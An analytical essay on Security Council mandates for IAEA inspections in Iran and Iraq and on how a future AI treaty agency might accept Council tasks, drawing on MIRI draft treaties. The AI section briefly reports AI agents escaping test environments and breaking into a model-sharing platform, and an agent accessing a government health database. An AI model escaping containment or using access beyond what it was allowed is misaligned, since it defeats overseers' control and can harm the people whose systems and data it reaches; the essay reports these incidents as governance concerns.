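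On 19 September nine members voted against the draft, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The six resolutions of 2006–2010, including their requests to the IAEA, took effect again on 28 September.

China, Iran and Russia argued in a joint letter to the UN dated 20 October that the three European states had no standing to complain, because they had stopped keeping their own commitments and had not exhausted the deal's procedure for settling disputes. If the snapback was void, all the provisions of Resolution 2231 ended under its paragraph 8 ten years after the deal's adoption day, as did the Council's consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue. On that view, the IAEA no longer had any Council task in Iran after 18 October.

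The Europeans replied a month later that they had started the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had acknowledged this. In July 2025 they had offered to extend the snapback deadline to allow more talks, but Iran had not accepted. They also pointed out that the process was complete three weeks before the resolution was due to end.

The text of Resolution 2231 favours the Europeans. Paragraph 11 requires only that a state that is party to the deal "believes" there is significant non-performance. The Council encouraged the parties to use the deal's procedure, but did not make this a condition. Under paragraph 9, the termination planned for October "shall not occur" if the earlier resolutions are already back in force.

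The objection about broken commitments is more serious. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the International Court of Justice held that a party that does not fulfil its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims from the same relationship. In 2023 the Europeans kept some sanctions on Iran that the deal had scheduled for removal, but by then Iran had been exceeding its limits for four years. The Europeans had also never left the deal. The United States had, and most of the Council rejected its attempt at snapback in 2020 for that reason.

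No court has ruled on the question. UN staff acted on the European view and notified member states that the sanctions were back. Russia and Iran continued to dispute even the Council's right to discuss the subject. According to Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025), Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, used a December 2025 meeting to criticise Slovenia, which held the presidency, for allowing a debate on "a non-existent agenda item". Iran's ambassador told the same meeting that the UN Secretary-General no longer had a mandate to report on Resolution 2231.

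The dispute came up again on 10 July 2026. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) says that Bahrain and the Council's five European members had requested a briefing. The Council voted eleven to two, with two abstentions, to go ahead, according to the United Nations' *Non-proliferation*. Because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes, a majority could keep Iran on the agenda, but it could not overcome a veto on matters of substance, as a September vote on the sanctions experts confirmed.

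### The Board's resolution of 20 November 2025

Because of the split, Grossi would be acting on the European view of the law if he reported on the restored resolutions, and on Iran's if he did not. The Board's 2015 mandate no longer helped him much, because the deal it concerned had reached its ten-year limit and hardly anyone was carrying it out.

The Board gave Grossi new instructions on 20 November 2025 in resolution GOV/2025/71, published as the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). Nineteen of the 35 members voted for it, China, Niger and Russia voted against, and twelve abstained. The Board told Grossi to "implement and report on" the resolutions of 2006–2010, with a report due before each of its quarterly meetings. It asked him to include details of Iran's uranium stockpile and centrifuges and to send the same reports to the Security Council. It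 also put the older resolutions back on its agenda.

The Board could give these instructions regardless of the Council members' views, because the Director General works under the Board's control. But the Board also took a position on whether the Council's resolutions were back in force, which was disputed. It noted that the Council's requests to the agency "have also been reinstated", and urged Iran to meet its legal obligations under the restored resolutions. The Board has no power to decide which Council resolutions are in force, so its statement could guide its own secretariat but could not settle the matter for Iran or the Council.

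According to Davenport, Corinne Kitsell, Britain's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that Iran was already legally obliged to do everything requested in the resolution. This is correct for the items she listed, such as access to declared facilities and accurate accounts of nuclear material, which Iran owes under its safeguards agreement. But Iran was obliged to suspend enrichment only if the snapback was valid. Although the Board had put both sets of duties in one text, Iran and its supporters could accept the safeguards duties and reject the suspension.

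Iran responded the same day by formally ending the Cairo agreement, which Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had signed on 9 September. The agreement set out how inspections would resume at all declared sites, including those that Israel and the United States had bombed. Araghchi blamed the resolution for disrupting cooperation with the agency.

### The non-compliance report of September 2026

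The Board had meanwhile delayed action on a separate dispute over Iran's safeguards agreement. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Grossi had concluded that three undeclared sites, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad, were part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had kept nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from the programme at Turquzabad until 2018, and the agency did not know where it had gone.

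The Board treated Iran's failure to cooperate as non-compliance under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute. It said that Grossi's inability to confirm that Iran's programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence under Article III.B.4. This partly addresses Joyner's concern, because the Board did not treat a lack of assurance as a violation.

The finding dates from 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, as Murphy (2026) notes in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) mistakenly places the finding in June 2026. The Board adopted a resolution that month, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, but the IAEA's text expressly recalls the 2025 finding.

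Misdating the Board's finding makes Iran's main defence look stronger than it is. Foreign ministry spokesman Esmaeil Baghaei argued that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain a finding made before they began. His argument is a more reasonable answer to the complaints the Board added in June 2026 about Iran's failure to provide information and access since the bombing.

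Article XII.C sets no deadline for reporting non-compliance to the Security Council. In June 2025 the Board postponed the report to give Iran time to change course, and it did so again in September and November 2025 and in March and June 2026. Britain, France, Germany and the United States cited these delays to argue that the Board should finally act. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they described the new resolution as having "one narrow purpose", to fulfil the Board's duty under the Statute. The Board did have that duty, but after five postponements in the hope of better behaviour, the report was hard to present as a formality, and Iran had some reason to see it as a form of pressure.

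The Board adopted the resolution on 9 September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. China, Niger and Russia again voted against it. The Board asked Grossi to send the Security Council and the General Assembly the new resolution, the two earlier ones on non-compliance, and his latest report. In a joint statement the same day, China, Iran and Russia said that the decision "lacks a legal basis" and risked politicising a technical matter.

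The Security Council learned little from the September report because it was already receiving Grossi's reports under the November 2025 resolution. But the September report gave it a reason to consider Iran that did not depend on snapback. Even if Resolution 2231 and all the earlier resolutions had expired, Iran would still have a safeguards agreement, and the Board would still have to report a breach of it.

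The Council met on 27 October at the request of Bahrain, Britain, Denmark, France, Latvia and the United States. Russia and China tried and failed to prevent the meeting, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Grossi urged Iran to let inspectors into all its nuclear sites. He also told the Council that since June 2025 the agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities. Iran's deputy ambassador, Gholamhossein Darzi, criticized the Council for its silence about the American and Israeli attacks.

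Grossi's statement about repairs was inconvenient for the United States, which had gone to war in February partly, President Trump said, to keep Iran from developing nuclear weapons. That inconvenience is some evidence that the agency still controlled its findings. The finding was limited, though, because inspectors lacked access. In February Grossi had reported that satellite images showed activity at some of the bombed sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, but his inspectors could not tell what the activity was for.

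### Whether the Board protected the inspectors or took sides

The November 2025 resolution can be defended as a way of keeping the inspectors' work lawful while the Council was divided, because it let Grossi answer that he was following his own Board. Otherwise he would have had to decide for himself whether the Council's old requests applied again, and whichever he chose, half the Council would have accused him of exceeding or neglecting his mandate. The safeguards agreement also required Iran to provide much of the information the resolution requested, such as the location of its enriched uranium.

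The case against the resolution is that the Board used its authority to support one side. Three of the resolution's four sponsors, Britain, France and Germany, had triggered the snapback, and the fourth, the United States, had bombed Iran five months earlier. Only just over half the Board voted in favour, whereas the Board had acted by consensus in 2015. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement afterwards.

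The inspection record gives only limited support to the claim that this lost the agency Iran's cooperation. In October and November 2025, before the vote, inspectors made ten visits to undamaged facilities. They had not been to any of the bombed sites, and Iran had taken no steps to carry out the Cairo agreement. Iran had already called the agreement void after the snapback, though it had not formally told the agency. After the vote, Iran continued to open undamaged sites. By 27 February 2026, it had let inspectors into each of them at least once since the June 2025 attacks, except a power plant in early construction that held no nuclear material.

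The war that began the next day did far more harm. At the Board's September 2026 meeting, the sponsors of the non-compliance resolution complained that Iran had allowed no inspections during the latest reporting period. The November 2025 vote therefore ended an agreement that might have been useful later, but it did not stop any ongoing inspections.

The Board could still have reduced the risk by telling Grossi to report the facts about enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water to both the Board and the Council, while stating that this did not settle which Council resolutions were in force. The reports would have contained the same information, and some of the twelve members that abstained might have voted for the text. Iran might have cancelled the Cairo agreement anyway, but with a weaker excuse. The sponsors had little interest in such a text because it would have left open the legal point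 they had just won at the Council.

Grossi's approach was more careful. When Iran wrote in February 2026 that military threats made normal inspections "legally untenable", he replied that Article 3 of the safeguards agreement required cooperation and that Iran could not make it conditional on the removal of threats. This argument did not rely on the Council's resolutions, so Iran could not answer it by disputing the snapback. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered in September to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which would make an existing duty subject to negotiation.

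The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the first attacks began, roughly enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months.

The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the attacks prevented the first inspection, due the next day. In February 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location. The IAEA needs to visit the plant whether or not the snapback was valid. Iran may operate it only if the snapback was invalid, and even then must let inspectors in.

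In a report on 13 November, the agency urged Iran to take "incremental steps" towards letting inspectors return (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). At a Board meeting six days later, the four Western sponsors accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran had told the agency earlier that month that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, but reaffirmed its "firm commitment to resume full implementation of its safeguards obligations" once conditions allowed (Associated Press, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*). Iran has made no comparable commitment to the restored Council resolutions, which it regards as void.

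## Ending a Council task

When the Security Council sets a task, it also determines, deliberately or not, what happens if its members later disagree about it. A task without an end date continues until the Council votes to stop it, while a task with an end date stops unless the Council votes to extend it. Either vote needs nine of the fifteen members and no veto, so a single permanent member can keep an open-ended task going by vetoing its termination, or end a fixed-term task by vetoing its extension.

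### Who can block an ending

Resolution 687 set no end date for the IAEA's work in Iraq. If fourteen Council members think an open-ended task is finished and one permanent member disagrees, that member can veto any resolution closing the task, which then continues. The United States and Britain had this power in 1998, when Russia wanted to close the nuclear file. An open-ended task stops the inspected government from waiting for the Council to lose interest, but it may also lead that government to conclude that no amount of cooperation will be enough.

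If the task has an end date, the same split has the opposite result, because one permanent member can end the task by vetoing an extension that the other fourteen members want. Russia ended the Joint Investigative Mechanism in Syria this way in 2017, and vetoed the extension of the UN panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in March 2024. An end date makes the Council review the task, but it also means the inspected state needs the support of only one permanent member to end it.

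Under snapback, the Council voted on whether to keep the old sanctions on Iran lifted, so a veto would restore them. In September 2025 South Korea, as that month's president, proposed a draft with a single operative paragraph to keep them lifted, according to Security Council Report. Only four members voted in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed allowing talks until 18 April 2026, but their draft failed by the same vote, as RFE/RL (2025) reported. It was an ordinary resolution, which Britain, France or the United States could have vetoed. This kind of procedure is therefore hard to pause once a state has started it.

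The reversal also worked only once. The sanctions that returned have no end date, so any of the three Western permanent members can veto a new attempt to lift them.

| Design | If the Council passes nothing | Who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended task | The task continues | A permanent member that wants it to continue |
| Time-limited task | The task ends on the set date | A permanent member that wants it to end |
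| Reversed vote (snapback) | The old resolutions return | A permanent member that wants them back |
| Ending on an agency's report | The task ends when the report arrives | No Council member, but the agency can withhold the report |

Seven members can also block any of the first three votes by withholding their support, which leaves at most eight votes in favour. The Council used the last design in 2016, when an IAEA report ended the earlier resolutions on Iran without a vote.

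### Iraq: the Council task stalls, 1998–2003

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iraq on 16 December 1998, just before the American and British air strikes. Its Council task remained in force, but Iraq would not let the inspectors back. The agency still had its older safeguards agreement with Iraq. It had been doing its ordinary safeguards work as part of the Council inspections, and now had to do that work separately.

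Annan (2000) forwarded a letter from Mohamed ElBaradei to the Council's president in *Letter dated 10 December 1999 from the Secretary-General*. ElBaradei wrote that the IAEA had "dual legal obligations" in Iraq, one set from the safeguards agreement and the other from the Council. Under its safeguards rules, the agency had to check Iraq's remaining nuclear material at least every fourteen months. It had completed the last check on 14 October 1998, so it had to begin another by 14 December 1999. ElBaradei warned that this visit "would not, and could not" replace the Council's inspections.

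A week after his letter, the Council created UNMOVIC in Resolution 1284. China, France, Russia and Malaysia abstained, according to the Congressional Research Service. With three of the five permanent members unwilling to vote for the resolution, Iraq probably saw little danger in rejecting it. UNMOVIC's inspectors did not enter Iraq for almost three years.

Five IAEA inspectors carried out the safeguards check at Tuwaitha from 22 to 25 January 2000, more than five weeks after the deadline, and IAEA (2000) reported that Iraq had cooperated. The agency made similar visits in January 2001 and January 2002. Iraq risked little by allowing them, because the inspectors looked only at sealed stocks of low-enriched, natural and depleted uranium, and the IAEA had removed all the weapons-usable material years before.

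These visits accounted for the uranium and kept the agency in contact with Iraqi officials, but the agency could not use them to answer the Council's questions. ElBaradei told the Council in January 2003 that the IAEA had been unable to reach any conclusion about Iraq's compliance after December 1998, even with satellite images.

In June 2001, Dillon and Baute pointed out that the impasse hurt both sides, because other states had no assurance that Iraq was not rebuilding its programme and Iraq had no way to show that it was complying. They also described two views of the 1998 bombing. One was that it removed the only practical source of assurance about Iraq's programme. The other was that it prevented the Council from lifting the oil embargo and so denied Iraq money for weapons. The second view helps explain why a permanent member might tolerate a stalled task, since the sanctions remained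 in place while nobody could certify that Iraq had disarmed.

### Iraq: a task without access, 2003–2007

Inspections resumed in November 2002 and ended when the inspectors left on 17 March 2003, before the invasion. The war removed the government the Council had wanted to disarm, but the task remained. In Resolution 1483, of 22 May 2003, the Council said it intended to revisit the inspectors' mandates but set no date.

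In June 2003, ElBaradei told the IAEA's Board, "Our Security Council mandate still stands," in a speech reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting, Vienna, June 16-20* (2003). But the occupying powers had indicated that they were taking over the search for prohibited nuclear activities. He kept the Action Team, by then called the Iraq Nuclear Verification Office, ready to return to Iraq.

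The agency did get one limited visit. Looters had broken into a store near Tuwaitha that held 1.8 tonnes of low-enriched uranium and 500 tonnes of natural uranium, which had been under IAEA seal since 1991. According to KSL, the United States had tried to keep the agency out of postwar Iraq and gave way reluctantly, under pressure from arms-control groups worried about the site. ElBaradei requested an inspection under the safeguards agreement, and the occupation authority agreed. Coalition forces flew seven inspectors in from Kuwait. The Arms Control Association reported that Pentagon officials stressed that the visit did "not set any precedent for future IAEA involvement in Iraq".

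The team worked there from 7 to 23 June 2003. The IAEA's *Implementation of the Safeguards Agreement between the Republic of Iraq* (2003) reports that some of the seals were gone. In one of the store's two buildings, many containers were missing or empty, and uranium compounds covered a large part of the floor. The inspectors recovered and repackaged what they could. They estimated that at least 10 kilograms might have been lost, none of it useful for making a weapon. ElBaradei could only ask the occupation authority to protect the nuclear material stored elsewhere in Iraq. The agency had a reason to be in the country under the safeguards agreement, but the occupying army decided what it could do there.

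Because the task had no end date, ending it required a Council decision that any permanent member could veto. The United States had used this to keep the task going in 1998. After the invasion, the United States and Britain controlled access to Iraq and could keep UN inspectors out without a vote, but Russia could now block them from formally closing the task.

Meanwhile, the Iraq Survey Group's 1,400 experts did the searching. UNMOVIC's acting head, Demetrius Perricos, told the UN Security Council at its *5710th meeting* (2007) that UNMOVIC had never seen the group's supporting documents, interview records or details of site inspections. Perricos, who had led the IAEA's first inspection in Iraq in 1991, had repeatedly asked the Council to revisit UNMOVIC's mandate. UNMOVIC kept 380 experts on its roster and continued to train them. Its last course, in Qatar, finished on 22 June 2007, a week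 before the Council abolished UNMOVIC.

The IAEA returned to Tuwaitha in August 2004, September 2005 and November 2006 for further safeguards checks. After one of them, ElBaradei said he hoped to complete the Council's mandate as well. The removal of the remaining sanctions on Iraq depended on its completion, according to UN News' *Iraq*. Iraq's new government instead asked the Council to terminate the mandate, in March 2005, November 2006 and April 2007.

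### Resolution 1762

On 29 June 2007 the Council decided "to terminate immediately" the mandates of UNMOVIC and the IAEA under its Iraq resolutions. Fourteen members voted in favour and Russia abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007) includes the text of the decision. The task had existed for the eight and a half years since December 1998, but inspectors had been in Iraq under it for less than four months of that time.

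Perricos told the Council of a "residue of uncertainty" and left members to decide whether to accept it. He did not declare Iraq's disarmament complete. Twenty-five Al Samoud 2 missiles and 326 missile engines were unaccounted for, and UNMOVIC did not know where more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with possible military uses had gone. ElBaradei's representative repeated the March 2003 finding that there was no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and said the IAEA would continue its work under the safeguards agreement once security allowed.

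Russia's ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, objected that the Council was closing the file without a certificate from UNMOVIC. He said Russia had often asked the sponsors, Britain and the United States, to submit the relevant parts of the Iraq Survey Group's report to the Council, but they had preferred not to. South Africa also wanted the decision to be based on a UN report. France replied, in effect, that some uncertainty remained but no longer justified such exceptional monitoring of a sovereign, elected government.

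France was right about the result, since UNMOVIC could not have certified anything without access. But Russia's complaint about the process was fair. Perricos said that sampling, interviews and the Survey Group's documents could have settled some of the open questions, and the sponsors could have supplied those documents with little effort. According to Heinlein, Churkin told reporters that Russia had not blocked the resolution because the issue had dragged on for so long and the text met some of Russia's requirements.

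The resolution affected the two inspection bodies differently. The Council had to decide what to do with UNMOVIC's archives, property and remaining money, and South Africa complained that the draft left the future of UNMOVIC's sensitive material and roster of experts unclear. The IAEA needed no such arrangements. It lost its special rights in Iraq but kept its staff, records and a safeguards agreement with the new government.

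### The veto of 17 September 2026

The snapback of 2025 restored two of the Council's own bodies for overseeing sanctions on Iran: the sanctions committee and a panel of independent experts to report on violations. The committee has no fixed term. The panel's mandate ran out on 26 September 2026, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

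The United States proposed extending the panel for a year. On 17 September eleven members voted in favour and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the extension, ending the panel's mandate. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the panel had never begun work, because members had to agree on its experts by consensus. The UN had proposed eight people, but Russia and China had apparently opposed them.

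According to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia repeated its argument that Resolution 2231 had expired. If it had, there was no panel to end. Voting no was still safe for Russia, because it would end the panel's mandate even if the snapback was valid.

The committee's mandate is open-ended, so Russia and China could not end it by veto. But they could keep it from doing much, because it too decides by consensus and any member can block its daily decisions. In June 2026 Colombia, as the Council's president, drafted a report covering the committee's first nine months. The committee had held no meetings in that time. It had considered thirteen requests to release frozen assets and let them through, but it had not approved an American update to the sanctions list. Russia and China also objected to the report, according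 to Security Council Report.

The sanctions themselves remained in force. The US deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the Council had lost its main source of "impartial, evidence-based reporting" on violations. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States could form a monitoring team as a substitute, similar to the one set up after the North Korea panel ended (AP's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026)). Such a team could collect evidence, but Iran and its supporters would see it as one side's investigation.

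The vetoes did not affect the IAEA's safeguards agreement with Iran or the Board's instructions to Rafael Grossi. As in Iraq in 1999, the agency had a legal basis for its work that no permanent member could remove.

But the comparison is weak evidence of which body was more useful, because they had different jobs. The experts were to report breaches of the sanctions, which cover arms deals, frozen assets and ballistic missiles. The IAEA verifies nuclear material and cannot take over that work.

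The agency's remaining legal authority also did not get its inspectors into Iran's bombed sites. An Iranian law passed after the 2025 attacks requires inspectors to get approval from the country's top security body before visiting any nuclear site, according to SpaceWar. Iraq allowed safeguards checks from 2000 to 2002, probably because they concerned uranium it had no reason to hide. In Iran, the agency most needs to see the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is at the centre of the dispute. Under the safeguards agreement, the agency can keep requesting access and report each refusal.

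### Signs that a task has outlived its purpose

A long loss of access is not enough to show that a task should end, because the inspected state could then end it by keeping inspectors out. By 2005 there were better signs that the task in Iraq should end. The suspected government had gone, other investigators had searched the country, and the Council had not acted on its stated intention to revisit the mandates. UNMOVIC was training people for inspections that never took place. In Iran, by contrast, the same government is in power, and nobody has verified what happened to the enriched uranium, so there is still something to inspect.

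Several clauses would have helped in Iraq:

- A date for the promised review. If Resolution 1483 had required the Council to meet within six months to consider a report from each inspection body, members would have had to discuss the task much earlier. No clause could have made them agree.
- A rule for lost access. After a year without inspections, the agency's duties could shrink to keeping its records and staying ready to return, with the full task resuming once inspectors got back in. The inspected state would still have all its obligations.
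- Separate endings for disarmament and monitoring. Dillon and Baute wanted the legal basis for such work to cover both immediate and long-term goals, with realistic ways to enforce the latter. The Council could have listed the material and equipment to remove or destroy, and ended that part of the task when the Director General reported that it was done. This would have taken the decision away from the permanent members, but they would then have put more pressure on the Director General.
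- A duty to hand over evidence. Any state that took over the inspectors' work would have to give them its documents and interview records, with protection for sources. UNMOVIC could then have given the Council a better-informed final assessment in 2007, even without returning to Iraq.

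## Terms on which an AI treaty agency could accept a Council task

As of December 2026, no treaty agency has the power to inspect AI development, so the Security Council could not assign an AI task on the model of Iraq or Syria even if its members agreed on one. But several governments and research groups want such an agency, and its founders could decide before the first request arrives how it would respond to the Council.

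### What exists now

One of the UN's two new AI bodies, the Independent International Scientific Panel, consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity, and it published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, according to CADE (2026), a civil-society project on digital policy. The UN says the panel also issues short briefs as the technology changes. One brief described how AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environments in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel can assess such an incident from evidence that others release, but it cannot demand entry to a data centre.

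The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a forum that the General Assembly set up for governments and others to exchange views (United Nations, 2026). Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. An advisory body to the UN Secretary-General had recommended a panel and a dialogue in its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. It considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one.

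In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a bilateral dialogue on AI and to open a channel for AI incidents. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) calls the deal "narrow". A channel lets two governments warn each other but gives no outside body a right to check what either reports.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, António Guterres asked states to agree by the following year on a framework with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). He wanted it to include all countries (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause but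 wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control (Lenta.ru, *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026).

The Security Council has held few meetings on AI. The first formal one was in July 2023 and the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). On 23 September 2026 the Council met for the first time specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. At the meeting, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess the most capable models. Xinhua's *UN meeting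 calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) summarises the speeches.

The permanent members disagreed about how AI should be governed. France argued that AI puts dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise within easier reach, which would make it a matter for the Council, and wanted common rules within the UN. China called for shared global governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide on its own controls. Given these positions, the Council could hardly agree on a general inspection task today, though it might agree on a narrow one after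 a serious incident.

### Where the Council appears in the draft treaties

The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ computing operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone who owned more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

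*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes similar technical rules but a more conventional organisation, the International Superintelligence Agency. The agency's organs are modelled on the OPCW's.

| Matter | US–China coalition | International Superintelligence Agency |
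|---|---|---|
| Governing board | The United States and China at first | 15 states, including the Council's five permanent members |
| Approving a challenge inspection | Both must agree | A majority of the board |
| Who pays | The board's members | All parties, with a floor and a ceiling on dues |
| Who receives the data | The United States and China, unfiltered | The board, limited to what is pertinent |
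| Taking a dispute to the Security Council | The board may do so | The board may do so |
| Before a state uses force | Appeal to the Security Council, except in emergencies | The same |
| A request from the Security Council | No provision in the articles on governance, inspections or disputes | The same |

Article XI of each draft deals with disputes. A state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the board finds a violation, it can call for sanctions. According to the commentary, the board's recommendations may go to the Security Council, as the OPCW's can. Article XII covers "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to air strikes on AI hardware. Unless time is short, a state should first try other measures, including an appeal to the Security Council.

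All of these clauses concern what the agency or its members may ask of the Council. The articles on governance, inspections, disputes and protective action in both drafts do not provide for the Council to ask anything of the agency. The drafters evidently expected the Council to hear appeals rather than to request work from the agency.

The agency could still end up doing much the same work under Article XII, which requires an attack to stop once the agency verifies that the threat has gone. To verify this, the agency would have to inspect a country that its members had just bombed, and Iran's example suggests that the country would be reluctant to let inspectors in.

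The two board members in the coalition draft both hold vetoes in the Security Council, so either could already block a task there. The board would automatically approve any task that both supported. Requiring its consent would therefore add no separate judgement, and the other parties to the treaty would have no vote on the task.

The International Superintelligence Agency would be more independent of the Security Council's five permanent members, since eight of its 15 board members could approve an inspection even if all five objected. But the inspected state must approve the inspectors, so a government that lost the vote could still reject the team. Syria kept out an OPCW team in 2021 by refusing one member a visa.

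Later publications do not resolve the question. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) recommends the coalition as a way to avoid pre-emptive attacks between states. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the conference version of their paper that the political will for it does not yet exist. An older draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), leaves the design of its agency to later negotiation.

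### How AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons

In Iraq, North Korea and Syria, governments owned what the inspectors came to see, but companies own most of the leading AI systems and the data centres that run them. The Council can bind the state where a data centre is, but that state must then compel the company under its own law, perhaps after a court case. Several states may each control only part of the operation. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country whose employee in another remotely operates chips in a third.

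Copying is a harder problem, because a trained model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training produces, and these fit in a computer file. Iraq no longer had its used reactor fuel once the last of it left the country in 1994, but a company can delete a model's weights in front of inspectors and keep a copy elsewhere. The IAEA can compare a state's nuclear accounts with what its inspectors measure, but nobody can account for copies of a file this way. Anyone can already download some models above the proposed training limit for free, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so the Council could not sensibly ask an agency to eliminate them.

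MIRI proposes counting AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and hard to make. This is the most promising approach because developing a leading model takes thousands of them. It suggests that an agency should accept a task such as finding out what a particular data centre holds and has been running, but not one that requires it to certify that a state has no copy of a model, because inspectors could never do so.

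The evidence inside a data centre consists largely of training code, activity logs and records of how the chips were used, all of which an operator can erase from another country. Both MIRI drafts give a state 24 hours to open a suspected site, and let officials search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. That rule would have helped at the Iraqi army camps in 1991, where the evidence left on lorries, but it doesn't prevent remote deletion. An agency would need the state to freeze the records before anyone discussed access.

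Inspectors could also leak what they find. The coalition draft sensibly forbids them to take data or storage devices out of a training facility, but this prevents outside experts from checking their analysis later, as they could with a soil sample. *Treaty-Following AI* says that states may find the monitoring required by AI agreements unpalatable, and proposes AI agents that refuse instructions that would breach a treaty. An agency would still have to check that the agents in use would refuse such instructions.

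The technology also changes too fast for a fixed threshold. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train now could be matched with about 3.7 × 10²² in three years, and with less than the 10²² threshold for supervision in a little over four. A single invention can speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by an estimated factor of 7.2. The Council took four years after the invasion of Iraq to close its task there. It should therefore describe the question it wants answered and let the agency set the numerical thresholds. Both MIRI drafts let the Director-General change a threshold at once for thirty days, after which the board must approve the change.

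Finally, the leading developers are in the United States and China, permanent members that could veto any binding inspection of their own companies. The Council has sent inspectors to Iraq, North Korea, Syria, Libya and Iran, none of which had a veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on Chapter VII measures. A permanent member could less easily stop questions from abroad, since AI incidents cross borders. The Center on International Cooperation notes that on the day of the Council's September 2026 meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

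### Accept, refuse or set conditions

An agency that accepted every Council task could inspect countries outside its own treaty, because the Council can order any UN member to admit inspectors. A new AI treaty might begin with only a few dozen members, and developers could move to countries that have not joined. Someone will also have to investigate a serious incident. If the agency declines, the Council may send a new body with no experience, or a frightened government may act on its own intelligence. Under the MIRI drafts, that action could include bombing a data centre. An inspection would at least give the government a reason to wait.

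One reason to refuse Council tasks is that the permanent members can veto any that concern their own companies. Every task would then concern other countries' companies, and the agency would look like the permanent members' instrument. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made a related point about the Council's 2025 debate on AI when it said that the permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945 while the technology changes faster than diplomats can agree. The agency's ordinary inspections may suffer too, as the IAEA's have in Iran. An agency that never worked for the Council could still report violations to it, and companies might trust that agency with more of their secrets.

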